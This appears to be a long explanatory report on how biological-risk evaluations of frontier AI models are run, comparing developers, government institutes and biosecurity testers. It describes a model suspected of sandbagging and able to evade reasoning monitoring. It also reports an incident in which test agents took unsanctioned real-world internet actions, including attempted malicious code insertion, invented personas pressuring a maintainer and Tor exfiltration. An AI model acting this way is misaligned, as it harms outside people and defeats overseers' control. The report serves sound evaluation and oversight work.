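SecureBio reports that the model tended to discuss concepts while withholding practical detail. The group thought this would probably limit the help a novice could get. An experienced scientist might still benefit, since high-level advice on where a project is likely to get stuck can be very useful to someone with bench skills. A count of refusals and answers wouldn't show that difference between users.

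Working scientists can also test a model on unpublished results. In one exchange, the model received a set of samples and a research aim, and proposed experiments that largely matched those in an unpublished study. It then correctly interpreted two figures from the study. The study is unlikely to have been in the model's training data, so this is better evidence of scientific reasoning than a correct answer about published work. The model also misread a published paper, and defended its mistake until the expert pointed it out.

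Twenty-two hours of testing by three experts is a small sample, and three others might have asked quite different questions. In two of the experts' specialist fields, the model refused so often that they had trouble finding the limits of its knowledge. They also didn't systematically test whether a determined user could get round its refusals. Still, readers can learn more from SecureBio's account than from OpenAI's largely unpublished red-teaming of GPT-6.2 Astra.

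### One pipeline and a public dashboard

Biology scores from different testers are hard to compare. NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains in the plan for its working group on biological evaluations that a result describes one system under one procedure. The instructions, tools, safeguards, scoring and human baseline can all change the result, sometimes by a lot. *Same Biology, Different Scores* reports that models can do well on a version of biology questions without code but score near the minimum when they have to run code, and that model rankings can flip.

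Even VCT scores differ between sources. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, from May 2026, gives a range of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. A month earlier, the highest score SecureBio had measured on the full test was GPT-5.5's 52.0%. Different settings or a different selection of questions could explain the gap, but a reader comparing the two figures might think the models had improved.

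SecureBio tries to avoid this by running every model through one standard pipeline with identical configurations. It publishes the results on a dashboard called Trends in Biology, which was partly funded by a grant of $18,550. SecureBio says the dashboard covers nine companies, more than three years of models and over a dozen measures, including some that test safeguards, such as BioTIER.

The dashboard also has a combined score, the Bio Capabilities Index, which uses the same method as the general capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The method estimates how difficult each benchmark is and how capable each model is from the same set of scores, so it can put models on one scale even if they weren't all tested on the same benchmarks. This is convenient for following the overall trend, but the method assumes that there is one underlying ability. The flipped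 rankings in *Same Biology, Different Scores* and GPT-6.2 Astra's mixed results are evidence against that assumption.

A standard pipeline can't remove every difference, because SecureBio doesn't control which version of a model it receives. For example, OpenAI had turned off the biological filter on the GPT-5.5 versions it supplied, while the refusal figures for GPT-5.4 included the effect of one. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how GPT-5.5's refusals would compare in public use. OpenAI also revised a GPT-6 Astra score because SecureBio had left web search on by mistake.

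The bigger long-term problem is that tests stop being useful as models improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models had rapidly approached the top score on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk, though the VCT was an exception at the time. VCT scores can still rise above 61%, but comparing models with human experts is no longer informative, because GPT-5.5 was already in the 100th percentile of experts on all four of SecureBio's question sets.

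Donoughe thinks this threatens the whole method. Experts can't write reliable answers to questions that are beyond them, so a test built from their knowledge can't measure a model that knows more. He suggests asking models to predict the results of experiments that nobody has yet done, and then doing the experiments. This wouldn't work for judging a new theory or research direction, whose value may take years to emerge. The approach would also make laboratory capacity more important to an independent group, and a roster of question-writers less important.

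### RAND, Sequitur Research and commercial firms

RAND's contribution is broader than SecureBio's. Its researchers have tested open-weight models and also examined how well AI agents handle specialised biological tools. They first used question sets, some with a realistic design scenario and some without, to test whether agents could choose the right tool for a job. They then gave the agents simple tasks with two real tools, in which the agents had to navigate the software and work out what information it needed.

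RAND also studies defences against an attack other than a model's refusal. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, describes model tests as "snapshots" in her interview with RAND, because testing the full path from a question to an attack is so hard. Her team recommends defences along that whole path, including screening of DNA orders, early detection of misuse and the ability to trace an attack to its source. A government can make better use of a high score on a test of screening evasion if it also knows how good the screening is.

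The two groups sometimes work together. According to Homeland Security News Wire, they jointly analysed conversations between novices and AI models from Active Site's laboratory trial. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of tacit knowledge wasn't the only thing holding the novices back.

Sequitur Research tests persistence in a simulated laboratory, where a poor decision early in a project can spoil several weeks of work. SecureBio's agentic tests, by contrast, mostly consist of separate tasks. Sequitur's results are hard to use for now because they have no threshold for concern.

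Commercial firms contribute too. Scale AI, the company behind the DualChem chemistry benchmark, studied how biology novices did on the VCT with help from language models. The novices averaged 28%, according to Hindustan Times, which is above the experts' 22% but far below the models' own scores. They evidently failed to get much of what the models could have told them, which testing the models alone would not have shown.

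### Classified knowledge and developers' consent

Supporters of government testing object that a group like SecureBio doesn't know what real attackers lack. SecureBio does have official connections. Mueller and Donoughe mention a research contract with the US center, a role in a contract to supply biology tests to the EU AI Office, and a national security briefing on what frontier models can do. But in a briefing SecureBio informs the officials, and none of this shows that it sees classified intelligence in return.

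RAND has closer ties to government. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says she worked at the White House and then at NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security risks. Her experience presumably helps her judge which capabilities matter, but a former official can't put classified information into a public benchmark.

The objection matters more for interpreting a test than for running one. Checking whether a model can explain a failed cell culture doesn't require a security clearance. A government may well know more about whether the explanation would remove an obstacle for a particular group, but it can still use SecureBio's scores as a starting point.

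The objection that independent groups depend on developers is harder to answer. SecureBio needs a company's consent to test an unreleased model or one without safeguards. It can test released models without a special arrangement, but their refusals may prevent it from measuring what they can do. In the ABC-Bench study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at the screening task, so Liu and colleagues could not measure how well these three leading models would have done it.

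Neither independent groups nor UK AISI can compel developers to give them access. But a developer has more reason to cooperate with a government institute, because shutting it out risks a quarrel with ministers who may later regulate the company, while shutting out SecureBio risks mainly bad publicity. Open-weight models are an exception, since testers can download them and remove their safeguards without anyone's permission.

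## The case for relying on developers' own evaluations, and how they differ

Developers don't need anyone's consent to test their own models. Outside testers usually get access late and only briefly. In April 2026, for example, SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for eight days. OpenAI had access to the model from the first day of training, had every later version, and could withhold it from release.

A large part of the developers' case is that they can test earlier. A company can test checkpoints, saved copies of a model from partway through training, and notice a rising biology score while there is still time to build safeguards. If an outsider finds the rise a week before launch, the company has to choose between delaying the launch and rushing a fix.

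A developer can also fine-tune a model (train it further on a narrower set of examples) to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. Modest further training had a large effect on the filtered protein models that UK AISI studied. Testers who can access a model only through the developer's interface generally can't fine-tune it.

Developers also know how customers use their products. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that OpenAI runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort, which lets the model work longest on each problem, and safety tests at the lowest settings, which are closer to what most people use. OpenAI calls the first result an upper bound, though better tools or fine-tuning might still raise it. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also took difficult test requests from real use. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model handled these requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol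 and was better at avoiding needless refusals. BioTIER instead relies on specialists' ideas of what users might ask. Real requests clearly help measure refusals, but they help less with measuring dangerous capability, because very few users are likely to attempt anything catastrophic.

The best argument for developers' evaluations is that they lead directly to decisions, whereas an outside group such as SecureBio can only recommend precautions. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes how, in May 2025, the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give meaningful help with biological weapons, so it released the model under a stricter tier of safeguards called ASL-3. Two months later OpenAI classified ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code, as "High" in biology and switched on the matching safeguards. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no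 definitive evidence that the model could help a novice with biological weapons. In *Risky Business*, NTI called the classification a significant step.

### OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, the day it released the model. The card groups the biology tests under three headings: tests for the High threshold, tests for the Critical threshold above it, and "additional informational assessments". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) quotes OpenAI describing a High model as one that could "meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm".

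OpenAI uses a fairly stable set of in-house tests for these decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 2026) lists eight. Four cover laboratory protocols, troubleshooting, virology and knowledge relevant to biological risk. The others mostly test how well the model predicts biological results, such as how a protein will function. OpenAI developed the risk-knowledge questions with an outside biosecurity consultancy, Gryphon Scientific. On that test, the model answers each question 32 times and its most frequent answer counts.

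Infobae reports that GPT-Rosalind-6 passed the High threshold on three of four tests and that OpenAI kept the model's High classification. The model would have fallen just short on the risk-knowledge test if OpenAI hadn't counted refusals as correct answers, which a less cautious company might not have done.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, reads the results as showing that GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on the High tests and made a small net gain on the Critical ones. OpenAI classified GPT-6.2 Astra as High. The company has also begun to prepare for a model that reaches Critical in biology, and is developing four representative scenarios to work out what threats and safeguards that would involve.

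The card also includes two new in-house tests, which OpenAI describes as exploratory. In one, Bio-Probe, a model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. As Turner quotes the card, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. This comes close to Donoughe's suggestion of testing models on experiments whose outcome nobody knows, and it costs less because the laboratory work is already done. But with only 21 results from seven people, a few unusual experiments could change the result.

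EUREKA-Bench tests whether a model can invent and build new methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as what an enzyme does or how stable a protein is. OpenAI scores each method's accuracy on data the model hasn't seen and scores its novelty separately, because neither accuracy nor novelty guarantees the other. OpenAI runs the test because scientific creativity might open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to anticipate. The problems are ordinary science, so a high score would be a warning about creativity in general but only indirect evidence about weapons.

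Outsiders did the remaining biology work: Sequitur Research's laboratory simulation, SecureBio's benchmarks and red-teaming by two experts in pandemic science. OpenAI gave the two experts a railfree variant and a secure place to work. They used short prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge looking for a first idea. Their low opinion of the model's inventiveness is therefore reassuring about an attacker who makes little effort, but it is much weaker evidence about an expert who spends weeks steering the model.

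These outside results don't agree well. According to Mowshowitz, Sequitur found large improvements over the previous model, SecureBio found some gains and some losses, and the two experts found the model weak. He suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some of the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI does report that the model shows more signs than GPT-6 Astra of being able to tell when it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

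A simpler explanation is that Sequitur's task takes many steps and rewards recovery from mistakes, so a model could get better at it without knowing more virology. The published scores are consistent with both explanations. OpenAI is in the best position to investigate because it can examine the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) across many versions. However, it also reports that in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring.

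### Anthropic's decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. According to MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, a model crosses CB-2 if it lets a well-resourced team replace the extremely specialised expertise needed to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon.

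Before releasing Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants, and concluded that the model could not do this. MCNAIR found that the decision depended mostly on red-teaming by experts and non-experts. In those sessions, models failed to show strategic judgement, produce expert-level ideas, or give technical advice with the right degree of confidence.

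Automated tests seem to have mattered less. The newest one for CB-2 that MCNAIR could find was in the Claude Opus 4.8 card of 28 May, and Anthropic had released several more capable models since then. The test was a "black-box" RNA sequence design task, which normally means the model can't see how the scoring works.

In 2025 Anthropic used a broader mix of evaluations. For Claude Opus 4, it ran trials to measure whether a model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon. It also used expert red-teaming, long virology tasks, a test of evading DNA screening, and LAB-Bench, the public benchmark that the US center also used. Many such tests have since become less useful because models score near the maximum.

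Anthropic has also changed its policy. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, says the model was the first assessed under version 3.0 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in February 2026. Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model passes a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk. It publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models together. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic has to discuss how that model changes the last report.

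In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* card, which also covers Mythos 5, placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

The classification then determines the safeguards. Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a CB-1 model, so it released the model with the same protections against chemical and biological misuse as Claude Opus 5. The company can also save work by comparing its models with one another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 starts from the finding that the model was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed.

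### The three kinds of programme side by side

The table summarises common practice, and individual bodies differ.

| | Developers | Government institutes | Biosecurity groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Choose safeguards and decide on release | Inform ministers and agencies, and help developers find weaknesses | Measure biological misuse risk for developers, officials and the public |
| Timing | Any point from training to public use | Usually a limited period before release, sometimes later | Days or weeks before release, with repeat tests afterwards |
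| Test items | Internal tests, some written with outside specialists | Mostly private questions, protocol tasks, agent tasks and jailbreak searches | Mostly private questions, agentic tasks and refusal prompts |
| Model versions | All, including early checkpoints | Those that developers supply, plus public and open-weight models | Those that developers supply, plus public and open-weight models |
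| Threat knowledge | Staff, hired experts and records of real use | Classified intelligence and other agencies' specialists | Laboratory experience and some official contacts |
| Decision threshold | High and Critical at OpenAI, CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic | None that binds a developer | None, though scores have expert baselines |
| Publication | System card, usually at release, without sensitive findings | Selective, often without model names | Reports on named models, some of them after release |
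| Comparability across companies | Poor | Good in principle, but few results are public | Best in public, through a standard pipeline |

The most important difference is that OpenAI and Anthropic have at least written down capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. A score from SecureBio or UK AISI can alarm people, but no rule requires any particular response to it. A government can still influence a release informally. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government, which asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners.

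Developers' own evaluations are hard to compare with one another, which weakens the case for relying on them. OpenAI defines High by the help a novice might get, while Anthropic defines CB-2 by what a well-resourced team could do without rare expertise. A reader therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether a High model from OpenAI is more or less dangerous than a CB-1 model from Anthropic. The companies also disclose different amounts. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model a light read and finds that it lacks many things Anthropic includes. SecureBio has no power over either company, but its results are more useful for comparing their models because it uses a standard pipeline.

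Knowledge of threats matters most near the upper thresholds. CB-2 is about a weapon that doesn't exist yet and a skilled team that might lack one kind of expertise. Anthropic can hire specialists to imagine such a team, but a government may know something about real ones. This is a reason to let officials see the evidence before a developer decides that a model falls just short of the threshold.

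### The developer as its own examiner

Critics object that the company chooses the threshold and the tests, writes the report, and profits if the model goes on sale. CB-2 shows how much can depend on wording. Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift" a well-resourced attacker, but judged that it would not replace the specialised expertise such a team needed. Both can be true, since a good assistant can speed up a team's work without replacing its best scientist. But the distinction is fine, and Anthropic drew it while having the most to gain from the lower classification.

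The choice of tests raises a similar problem. When a model gets top marks on every automated test, Anthropic can reasonably reply that the tests cover only some of the skills a weapon would require. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz answers that if a model aces all the tests for a property, the developer should either presume the model has it or find better tests. He complains that Anthropic acknowledged the confusion and then went ahead largely on "vibes". He also worries that Anthropic now uses Claude to do much of the work of evaluating Claude.

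Red-teaming by specialists is real evidence, and it may be better evidence about scientific judgement than another set of multiple-choice questions, so "vibes" seems too harsh a description of the Mythos 5.1 decision. Mowshowitz's point about accountability is stronger. Outsiders can check whether a score of 85% is above 80%, but they would need to see the conversations to check whether experts were right to find a model's strategic judgement poor. Moving from scores to overall judgement therefore makes sense scientifically, but it makes the public more dependent on the company's honesty.

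So far, developers don't seem to always choose the convenient answer. Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025 both took the more restrictive option without proof that they had to, even though stronger safeguards also block some legitimate biologists. Both models still went on sale, though. A classification that would keep a product off the market is a harder test of a company's good faith, and neither company has yet announced that a model has reached Critical in biology or CB-2.

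Companies also make ordinary mistakes in their own testing. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs, according to the model card's change log. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the log, but the correction came nearly three weeks after the release, when most readers were probably no longer looking at the card.

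### How cards report outside tests

Developers respond to criticism that they evaluate their own models by pointing out that they also commission outside tests and quote the results. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reported the large improvements Sequitur found alongside the small changes on its in-house tests. A company intent on hiding bad news would have left out Sequitur's less reassuring results.

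Going by the section numbers Mowshowitz gives, however, the card puts the results from both Sequitur and SecureBio under "additional informational assessments", separate from the tests OpenAI uses to assess the High and Critical thresholds. Sequitur's simulation had no threshold, so it could not have triggered a higher classification by itself anyway. OpenAI may well have taken these findings into account, but the card's published structure doesn't commit it to doing so.

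How much readers learn also varies a lot. For the exercise with the two pandemic scientists, OpenAI published the set-up and a short verdict from the scientists' internal report. There is good reason to withhold the ideas the scientists were looking for. It is less obvious why the number of attempts, the hours spent or how the experts reached their verdict would help an attacker, and without those details readers can't tell how hard the experts tried.

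Anthropic's cards are longer, but they give little space to outside testers. Mowshowitz calls the Claude Opus 4.5 card a 150-page book, but complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that it mentions several tests without giving the results. He is more critical of Google, whose Gemini 3 Pro overview did this much more often. The Opus 4.5 card (Anthropic, 2025) has about a page on UK AISI's testing and less than a page on red-teaming with the US center. The Claude Opus 4.6 card covers both expert red-teaming and the US center's red-teaming on a single page.

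A developer's short summary of outside testing can be accurate, and some findings are too sensitive to print, but readers can check the summary only if the tester also publishes something. Two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched, SecureBio released its own account and a full technical report with its methods and limitations, including the gap in the model's trained refusals that OpenAI had fixed before release. SecureBio also stated that OpenAI had suggested ways to get the best performance from the model but had left the choice of methods to SecureBio.

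Government findings are harder to check in this way because the British and American institutes publish few of them. The only public account of their biology work on a particular model may be the page or half-page that the developer writes about it.

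## How much access outside testers need

Outside testers can find faults only in the versions of a model they can use. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give external evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a classification to fill that gap. It treats access to the model, information about it and time to test it separately, because plenty of one doesn't fully make up for a lack of another. A tester who knows everything about a filter but has only three days to probe it will probably find few of its weaknesses.

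Developers can give outside testers access to the model itself in small steps. The table lists these steps from the access every customer has to the access companies guard most closely.

| Access | What a tester can find out | Who is known to have had it |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | What help ordinary users get | Anyone, once the model is public |
| Early interface, safeguards on | Whether the product about to launch refuses what it should | SecureBio, for GPT-6.2 Astra |
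| System-level filters off | Whether the model's own training makes it refuse | SecureBio, for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra; UK AISI, in cyber tests |
| Railfree variant | What the model can do | SecureBio, for GPT-5.6 Sol and both Astra models; OpenAI's two pandemic-science experts |
| Reasoning traces | Whether a low score reflects inability, refusal or holding back | METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents |
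| Information about safeguard design | Where the safeguards are likely to be weak | UK AISI, from Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Model weights | What the model could do after someone retrains it | Anyone, for open-weight models |

Testing through the public interface needs no permission, but it comes too late to stop a bad release. Request limits may also leave a tester with too few answers for reliable statistics. And an ordinary account no longer gives access to all the answers that some customers can get. Infobae reports that OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind-6, the biology model that refuses less, only to organisations with a legitimate life-science mission, a credible use and control over who can log in. Government bodies have a separate route, for approved work on biosecurity, health preparedness and biodefence.

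Early access to the finished product lets outside testers start before launch but solves little else, because all the safeguards are still on. SecureBio therefore asks for a version as close as possible to the one planned for launch, as well as versions without filters or safety training.

Reasoning traces help explain a bad score because they can show whether a model failed to work out an answer or withheld it. The output may be equally useless in both cases. The traces are less dependable than they used to be, though, given OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra can evade monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. Charnock and colleagues also mention a kind of help that is easier to provide. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR couldn't check the statement, but OpenAI would be embarrassed if those results later came out and contradicted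 it.

Information about safeguards saves testers from guessing. A tester who fails to get past a filter in a week may have met a strong filter or tried the wrong things. If the developer explains how the filter works and how often it misses, the tester can concentrate on the doubtful cases. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (September 2025), UK AISI reports that Anthropic and OpenAI gave it in-depth access of this kind, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. By July 2026, UK AISI was also attacking the monitors that frontier companies use internally, to test how well they hold up.

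A tester who has the model's weights can retrain it on any data and examine its internal workings. Developers can provide part of this access without sharing the weights, for example by letting a tester fine-tune the model through an interface or see the probability it gave to each possible next piece of text. A tester who sees only finished answers has to ask each question many times to estimate how reliably the model gets it right. Seeing the probabilities reduces the number of repeats needed, which partly compensates for a short testing period.

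Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access. Everything in the table down to the reasoning traces falls under the shallowest level, "black-box" access, because the tester only enters questions and reads the output. They think this level may be enough for a minor update. For a big jump in capability they suggest partial access to the model's internals, and full access where the decision to release depends on the result.

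### The GPT-6.2 Astra assessment

The best-documented biology case shows how much a tester can find without seeing the model's internals. OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio tested several variants built on the same checkpoint: one with its biological filters off, a railfree one, and others with full production safeguards.

The fault appeared on the agentic task about getting past DNA order screening. Earlier pre-release checkpoints with their filters off had refused every request on this task, while the first GPT-6.2 Astra variant refused 2.1%. In some cases it replaced the hazardous input with a harmless one and kept helping. That lowers the direct risk, but SecureBio warned that the same help could carry over to harmful inputs.

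SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. On 6 November SecureBio received updated launch candidates, and with the filters off the new variant refused 100% of the requests. All three production configurations also refused 100%, because the filter blocked the requests. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

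A tester with only the production versions would have recorded 100% both before and after the repair. The filter stopped every request, so those results would not have shown what the model would do on its own. OpenAI could have launched a model whose second layer of protection was almost absent for this task, despite a perfect outside test result.

The railfree variant wouldn't have revealed the fault either, because OpenAI supplies it so that testers can use a model that doesn't refuse. But it scored 69.8% on the same task, close to the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant, so the help the faulty version gave would often have been competent. SecureBio needed both versions to see that the model was capable of the task and didn't refuse to help with it.

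The jump from 2.1% to 100% doesn't prove that the repair extends beyond the tested task. OpenAI knew what sort of task had failed, and a developer in that position can train a model to refuse that task without making it more cautious about similar ones. SecureBio partly protects against this by giving developers only summary statistics and by keeping a private reserve of tasks to check whether a model does suspiciously well on the ones it has shared. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's card as saying that the company adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling after seeing "regressions in jailbreak resistance", but it is unclear from the quoted line whether this was the same repair or a broader one.

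The length of access mattered as much as the choice of variants. If SecureBio had had only eight days, as it did for GPT-5.5, its access would have ended on 2 November, four days before the updated variants arrived. It would have found the fault but been unable to test the repair.

### What other testers have been given

SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for six weekdays, from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI supplied two checkpoints with the biological filter switched off, but neither was railfree, so the model itself still refused some requests. On most tasks in ABLE, SecureBio's protein-design test, the model refused so often that SecureBio could conclude very little from the few remaining answers. By GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI was also supplying a railfree variant.

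Even the longer assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra was shorter than European guidance suggests. The EU's code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, and SecureBio's final report came at the end of the fifteenth business day. Other testers have had much less time. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had under a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In their view, a tester with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests, but can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, leaving the tester with careful results on a version that nobody will use.

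The US center probably has some of the deepest access, but NIST says only that the models it receives have "reduced or removed safeguards". That could mean a disabled filter, a variant without guardrails, or something in between.

UK AISI has had deep access to some models and none to others. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute tested that model without the public version's cyber guardrails. But it got no access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before the September 2026 launch, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. Only approved partners could use Mythos 5.1 after the launch, so the institute couldn't test it through a public interface either.

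The obstacle was partly political. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. Neither company confirmed this to ITPro. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It also quotes his warning that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Detailed knowledge of Anthropic's safeguards is of limited use to UK AISI if it never gets access to Anthropic's newest model.

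Testers of open-weight models don't face these limits. UK AISI and the US center could assess the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, without special access from its developer, and RAND's researchers could remove the safeguards from the models they tested. Testers get the deepest level of access in the table, with no deadline. However, they usually get it only once the weights are public, and a developer can't fix copies that other people have downloaded. If SecureBio had found the GPT-6.2 Astra fault in an open-weight model a week after release, OpenAI could have done little about it.

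Open-weight models are also an imperfect substitute for closed ones in testing. In UK AISI's cyber tests, two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If biology follows a similar pattern, a tester who relied only on open-weight models would be some months behind the frontier.

### Leaks and cost

Developers have security reasons to limit outside testers' access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering with it, stolen login details and access that continues after the test should have ended. The paper comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google's support for the project deserves some weight, although the paper argues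 for making outside access safer and doesn't oppose it. It covers independent testers but not government regulators.

The access that makes a test informative also creates some of the dangers. A model variant without guardrails will also help a malicious employee of the testing organisation. Notes on how a filter fails would be useful to an attacker. The output probabilities that save testers time can reveal details of a model's size and design. A group that works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another.

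Testing also takes up developers' time. Staff have to prepare the variants, answer questions and supervise the access, often while they are also preparing a launch. A thorough test may delay the launch.

Charnock and colleagues think practices from other industries can deal with most of this. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while the tester works through an interface, accounts can expire automatically, and one person at the company can coordinate the work. They admit some of the more ambitious technical solutions, which would let a tester examine a model without seeing its confidential details, are still too slow and cumbersome for large models.

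The risk of leaks seems a good reason not to hand out weights, but a fairly weak reason to withhold railfree variants. A stolen copy of the weights can't be recalled, whereas a developer can close an account and check what its holder asked. SecureBio found the most important fault in GPT-6.2 Astra without seeing the weights, and there is no comparable public example in biology of a fault that a tester could find only by inspecting a closed model's internals. Such faults may well exist, but so far the evidence of benefit is much better for the access levels in the middle of the table than for those at the bottom.

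### UK AISI's accident

An honest tester can still lose control of a model. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 cyber evaluation in which AI agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. Staff ran it 122 times across seven models. They had switched off the developers' cyber filters and given the agents open internet access so the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations.

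Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 cases, which occurred in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

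The activity began on 25 July. Security staff noticed it on 28 July, when data left a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They contained it within about an hour. UK AISI found no evidence that real-world harm resulted, but acknowledges that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on the alertness of people outside the institute.

The agents used an internet connection that staff had left open, so this wasn't an escape. Nobody had built real-time monitoring for the test. Some agents wrongly believed they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules because their instructions were misconfigured, but agents with correct instructions sometimes misbehaved too. Staff also hadn't explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online, a factor the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights from UK AISI's technical report. The institute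 had thought such instructions unnecessary for models with alignment training. It also admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved.

A smaller warning had come in April. UK AISI put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and the agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was.

After the July incident, UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) announced that the institute could resume most of its testing. Working with the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. The accident therefore interrupted the institute's most sensitive cyber work for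 about two months, on top of any harm it risked to outsiders.

Two weeks later, The Vanguard USA reports, the US center and two US security agencies issued their own guidance, a set of ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, particularly unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Under the guidance, an agent should reach only an approved list of network addresses, through a monitored gateway. It also says that after an incident, senior leaders should be satisfied that the risk is acceptable before testing resumes.

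The accident is a better argument for secure test environments than for giving testers weaker models. The missing filters may have contributed, and UK AISI accepts that its configuration was partly responsible. But the agents could reach real people only because they had internet access, which many biology tests don't need. In ReproBAIT, for instance, agents rebuilt protein-design tools without any connection. A developer could reasonably ask to see how a tester contains its agents before supplying a model without guardrails, and a well-run institute should be able to show it.

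### What remains undisclosed

SecureBio is unusually open about the access it gets. Its policy is to publish which configurations it had for each test and for how long, and to say when the access wasn't good enough to judge a model. Developers can see a report before publication and ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they can't have unfavourable results removed.

Governments disclose much less. NIST doesn't name the developers that supply models with reduced safeguards or say how long a typical test lasts. In its post on its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, UK AISI doesn't specify which tools or safeguard details it received. Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon but didn't list all the other models the institute was testing. The published accounts of UK AISI's 2026 cyber tests show that the developers' cyber filters were off, but not whether the institute also gets models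 with the biological filters off, or railfree variants for biology.

This makes it hard to know what it would mean if neither government institute reported a fault like the one SecureBio found. The institutes may have tested the model without its filters and found its own refusals sound, or they may have had only the production version, on which the faulty GPT-6.2 Astra also refused everything.

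## What refusal data show

Even with the right version of a model, a tester has to decide which responses count as refusals. This is not always obvious, because models sometimes decline a request and then help with it.

### Counting a refusal

A refusal is easiest to record when the developer's filter blocks the request, because the interface returns a code and the tester doesn't have to read anything. If the filter lets the request through, the model may decline in its own words, or it may answer only part of the question for safety reasons, which is a partial refusal. In the most awkward case, the model declines, suggests a safer alternative, and then gives the user much of what they wanted, presented as that alternative.

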